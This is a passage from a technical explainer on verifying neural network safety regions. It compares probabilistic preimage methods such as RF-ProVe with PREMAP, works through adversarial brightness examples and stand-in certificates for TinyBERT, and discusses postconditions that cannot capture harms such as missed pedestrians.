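Coverage also depends on how one weights the inputs. A region that covers 90% of the safe volume may cover a much smaller share of the inputs the system receives in use. PREMAP2 can give likely inputs more weight if someone can specify how likely they are.

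### Regions that are probably almost safe

Other methods allow some unsafe inputs into the region in exchange for speed. For large networks, one of the methods in NNV's 2025 competition entry gives only probabilistic guarantees, as Kaulen and colleagues report. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues published in November 2025, aims to return a set of boxes for which two statements hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

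- The boxes cover at least a fraction c of the weakest precondition's volume.
- At most a fraction ε of the boxes' own volume is unsafe.

Their tool, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. Each tree divides the domain into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes in which every sample was safe, tests each with n new random inputs, and discards a box if any of them is unsafe. The number of new inputs is

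n = ln δ / ln R

where R = 1 − ε is the required safe fraction. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the chance that n random inputs are all safe is below Rⁿ, which equals δ. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379, however large the network is and however many inputs it has.

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP:

| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe | Unsafe share, RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
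| Collision avoidance | 15 polytopes, 90.8% coverage, 12.8 s | 15 boxes, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 0.06% |
| Cart and pole | 66 polytopes, 75.5%, 32 s | 22 boxes, 76.8%, 4.5 s | 0.3% |
| Spacecraft landing | 97 polytopes, 75.1%, 85 s | 42 boxes, 75.6%, 59 s | 0.3% |
| Aircraft formation | 1,002 polytopes, 78.7%, 656 s | 136 boxes, 90.1%, 66 s | 0.3% |

RF-ProVe was faster on every task, and the estimated unsafe share stayed below the 0.5% limit. Without the test on new inputs, the unsafe share was about 3.5% on the last two tasks.

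The formal guarantee is weaker than the two statements above suggest. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. If RF-ProVe tested 500 boxes that each fell just short of the required safe fraction, the chance that at least one would pass is about 39%. RF-ProVe also skips the new test for any box that already contains at least n training samples, all of them safe. It used those samples to help choose the box, so they aren't an independent test of it.

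The coverage theorem needs far more data than the experiments used. For the cart and pole, which has four inputs, trees of the chosen depth would need more than a billion training samples. The theorem also assumes that the true safe region is a union of boxes, but even the example network's safe region isn't one. The coverage figures in the table are therefore sampling estimates, like PREMAP's.

One advantage of sampling over a proof is that the sampled inputs can be run on the deployed hardware, so the estimate can include the effects of rounding.

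### What an adversary can find in a 99.9% safe region

Suppose a network takes greyscale images with 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and its output is unsafe exactly when the average brightness is above 0.532. If each pixel's brightness is chosen independently and uniformly at random, the average is nearly always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Only about 0.1% of all possible images are unsafe, so the set of all images is a 99.9% safe region.

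An adversary can make a typical random image unsafe by adding 0.033 to every pixel, capping values at 1. Unsafe inputs also occur without an attack, since many ordinary photographs have an average brightness above 0.532. The 99.9% figure applies to images of random noise, which a camera almost never produces.

If the threshold were 0.538, only about 0.01% of images would be unsafe. To show with 99.9% confidence that a region is at least 99.9% safe, 6,905 random samples must all be safe. This region would pass that test about half the time, but an adversary could reach an unsafe image with a slightly larger change in brightness.

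A sound region contains no unsafe images, even if it has only 50% coverage. A probabilistic region is more useful for estimating how often random inputs cause failures. If a controller runs 20 times a second on independent random inputs from a 99.9% safe region, it gives an unsafe output about once every 50 seconds.

### When the certified network is a stand-in

The BernBRS certificate for film reviews covers only the Bernstein network that imitates part of TinyBERT. Albool and Shoukry report that the two networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of the test sentences, but the networks could still give different answers on other inputs in the certified region.

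Transferring the region takes a bound on the difference. Let m be the original network's margin and m̂ the stand-in's, and suppose someone proves that

|m(x) − m̂(x)| ≤ Δ for every x in the domain

Every input with m̂(x) ≥ Δ is then safe for the original network, so one can certify the stand-in against that stricter condition. For the example network, requiring a margin of 0.1 instead of 0 would reduce the safe region's area from 2.75 to about 2.60, so coverage would be at most 94%. Murray's rounding allowance works the same way, with the exact network standing in for the floating-point program.

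Nobody has proved such a bound for TinyBERT. Albool and Shoukry also tested 6,321 words on TinyBERT itself, and for those words the test is better evidence about TinyBERT than the certificate.

The running-robot result needs a similar bound on the robot's motion, because Albool and Shoukry's linear model can become inaccurate when a foot touches or leaves the ground.

### Harms that a postcondition can't describe

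The collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu has five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that score possible turns. An engineer can write "if the intruder is close and straight ahead, don't advise flying straight on" as inequalities on these inputs and outputs. If the postcondition is that the network doesn't advise flying straight on, the weakest precondition is the set of situations in which it gives other advice. The engineer can then check whether this set includes every situation where flying straight on would be dangerous.

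Suppose a car's camera network has to report every pedestrian. The weakest precondition of "the network reports a pedestrian" is the set of images for which it does so. Even if computed exactly, this set would leave out images of pedestrians that the network misses and include images of other objects that it mistakes for pedestrians. The engineer needs to know whether the set contains every image that shows a pedestrian, but no one can write "this image shows a pedestrian" as a formula on pixel values. Marzari and colleagues left image data out of their tests partly because pixel values lack this kind of meaning.

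Engineers therefore usually check a narrower condition. For an object detector in VNN-COMP, the condition is that at least one bounding box still identifies the same object after small changes to a given image. Proving this can rule out some failures on images close to that one, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different pose or on a different street.

The same problem arises with networks that process language. Another VNN-COMP problem set concerns filters that should recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its designers wrote variations of each question, converted each variation to a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around each group. Ladner and colleagues describe the task as proving that the filter gives the right label everywhere in a box. But a box can leave out other ways of asking the question, and can contain points that match no sentence.

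A second network can make some of these conditions easier to write. In another problem set, a generator network distorts a handwritten digit according to a few adjustable numbers. The verifier analyzes the generator and the classifier as one network. The postcondition still requires the correct label, but the input region now describes a range of realistic distortions. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so applying it to real images would require evidence that the generator represents them well enough.
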